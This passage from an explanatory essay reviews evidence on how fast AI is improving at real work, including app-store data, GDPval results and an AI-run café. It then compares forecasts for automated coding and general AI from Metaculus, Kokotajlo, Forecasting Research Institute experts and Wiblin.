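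The study also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had risen since the middle of 2025. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. Either the additional apps are poor, or users take time to find them. The data exclude software that companies write for internal use, and the study did not measure quality directly. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) found a similarly modest effect in packages of shared code. Packages that appeared after ChatGPT had about 13 updates in their first year, compared with six for those from 2014, but the figure had already reached ten in 2019, before modern AI coding tools existed.

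These studies describe people working with AI, so they don't directly show how much harder real tasks are for AI alone. The effect is also becoming harder to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, so the time each task takes no longer shows how much they get done.

Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) that results on OpenAI's real research tasks have stayed flat while scores elsewhere rose. This is one commentator's reading of one company's results. If he is right, the gap between test scores and performance on the job is growing in AI research, the field where automation would speed up everything else, and a fixed correction for that gap would be too small.

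In the experiments that Wiblin collected, how close models come to human performance depends on the type of task. In September 2025, the best models beat experienced professionals at about 40% of the tasks in GDPval, an OpenAI test of well-defined work from 44 occupations. By July 2026, graders preferred the professional's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, though the later graders were AI systems. In a simulated vending-machine business that starts with $500, models made about $10,000, ten times as much as a year earlier, but the test's designers think a good human player would make over $60,000.

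AI systems did worst at running real businesses. Andon Labs put one in charge of a café in Stockholm. The system hired two baristas and arranged electricity and internet access, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no way to cook them and sometimes forgot to order food at all. After two months, the café's bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000. Many cafés run by people fail too, so the kind of mistakes the system made is more informative than the loss. Wiblin thinks one of the most important open questions is whether AI is improving faster at tidy tasks or at messy ones, and he knows of no test that could settle it. The worked example depends on the answer, because its correction stays constant only if AI improves at both at the same rate.

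### What the current dates refer to

In the first quarter of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He did so partly because the group had switched to METR's newer set of tasks and partly because METR had tested more models.

By July 2026, about 1,800 people on the forecasting website Metaculus had predicted when "weakly general AI" would arrive, with a central date of August 2028. The question requires a single system that can pass a type of Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on a school mathematics exam and explore the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The central date for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. This system must pass a harder Turing test, answer expert questions, write programs and assemble a complicated model car, so the forecast also depends on robotics.

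*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) uses a more demanding standard, under which AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists.

| Event | Forecasters | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | mid-2028 |
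| Weakly general AI | Metaculus | August 2028 |
| First general AI system | Metaculus | October 2032 |
| AI better than top professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | Experts | 2050, if before 2100 |
| The same | Superforecasters | 2047, if before 2100 |

Superforecasters are people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. The forecasts in the last two rows are conditional on arrival before 2100. If the experts put the chance of that at 80%, and half of that chance falls before 2050, their overall chance of arrival by 2050 is only about 40%.

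Wiblin forecasts a different event, the full automation of AI research and development. He would be shocked if it happened in 2026, can imagine it in 2027 and finds it plausible in 2028. But he also sees a real chance that it takes until the mid-2030s. Developments in 2026 shortened his timeline by about a year.

Some of the disagreement comes from the definitions, since a company could automate its programming long before AI outperforms the best lawyers and managers. But if METR's trend continues, definitions alone can't explain a 22-year difference. At one doubling every four months, the horizon would double 66 times between 2028 and 2050. Even at one every seven months, it would double almost 38 times, growing by a factor of over 200 billion, which is more than any plausible allowance for messier tasks. Anyone who accepts 2028 for the Automated Coder and 2050 for the Institute's definition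 must expect the trend to slow sharply, or expect some occupations to need abilities that the horizon doesn't measure. The Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. This is a good reason to doubt the experts' short-term forecasts, but benchmarks can't show whether the experts are wrong about occupations that no benchmark covers.
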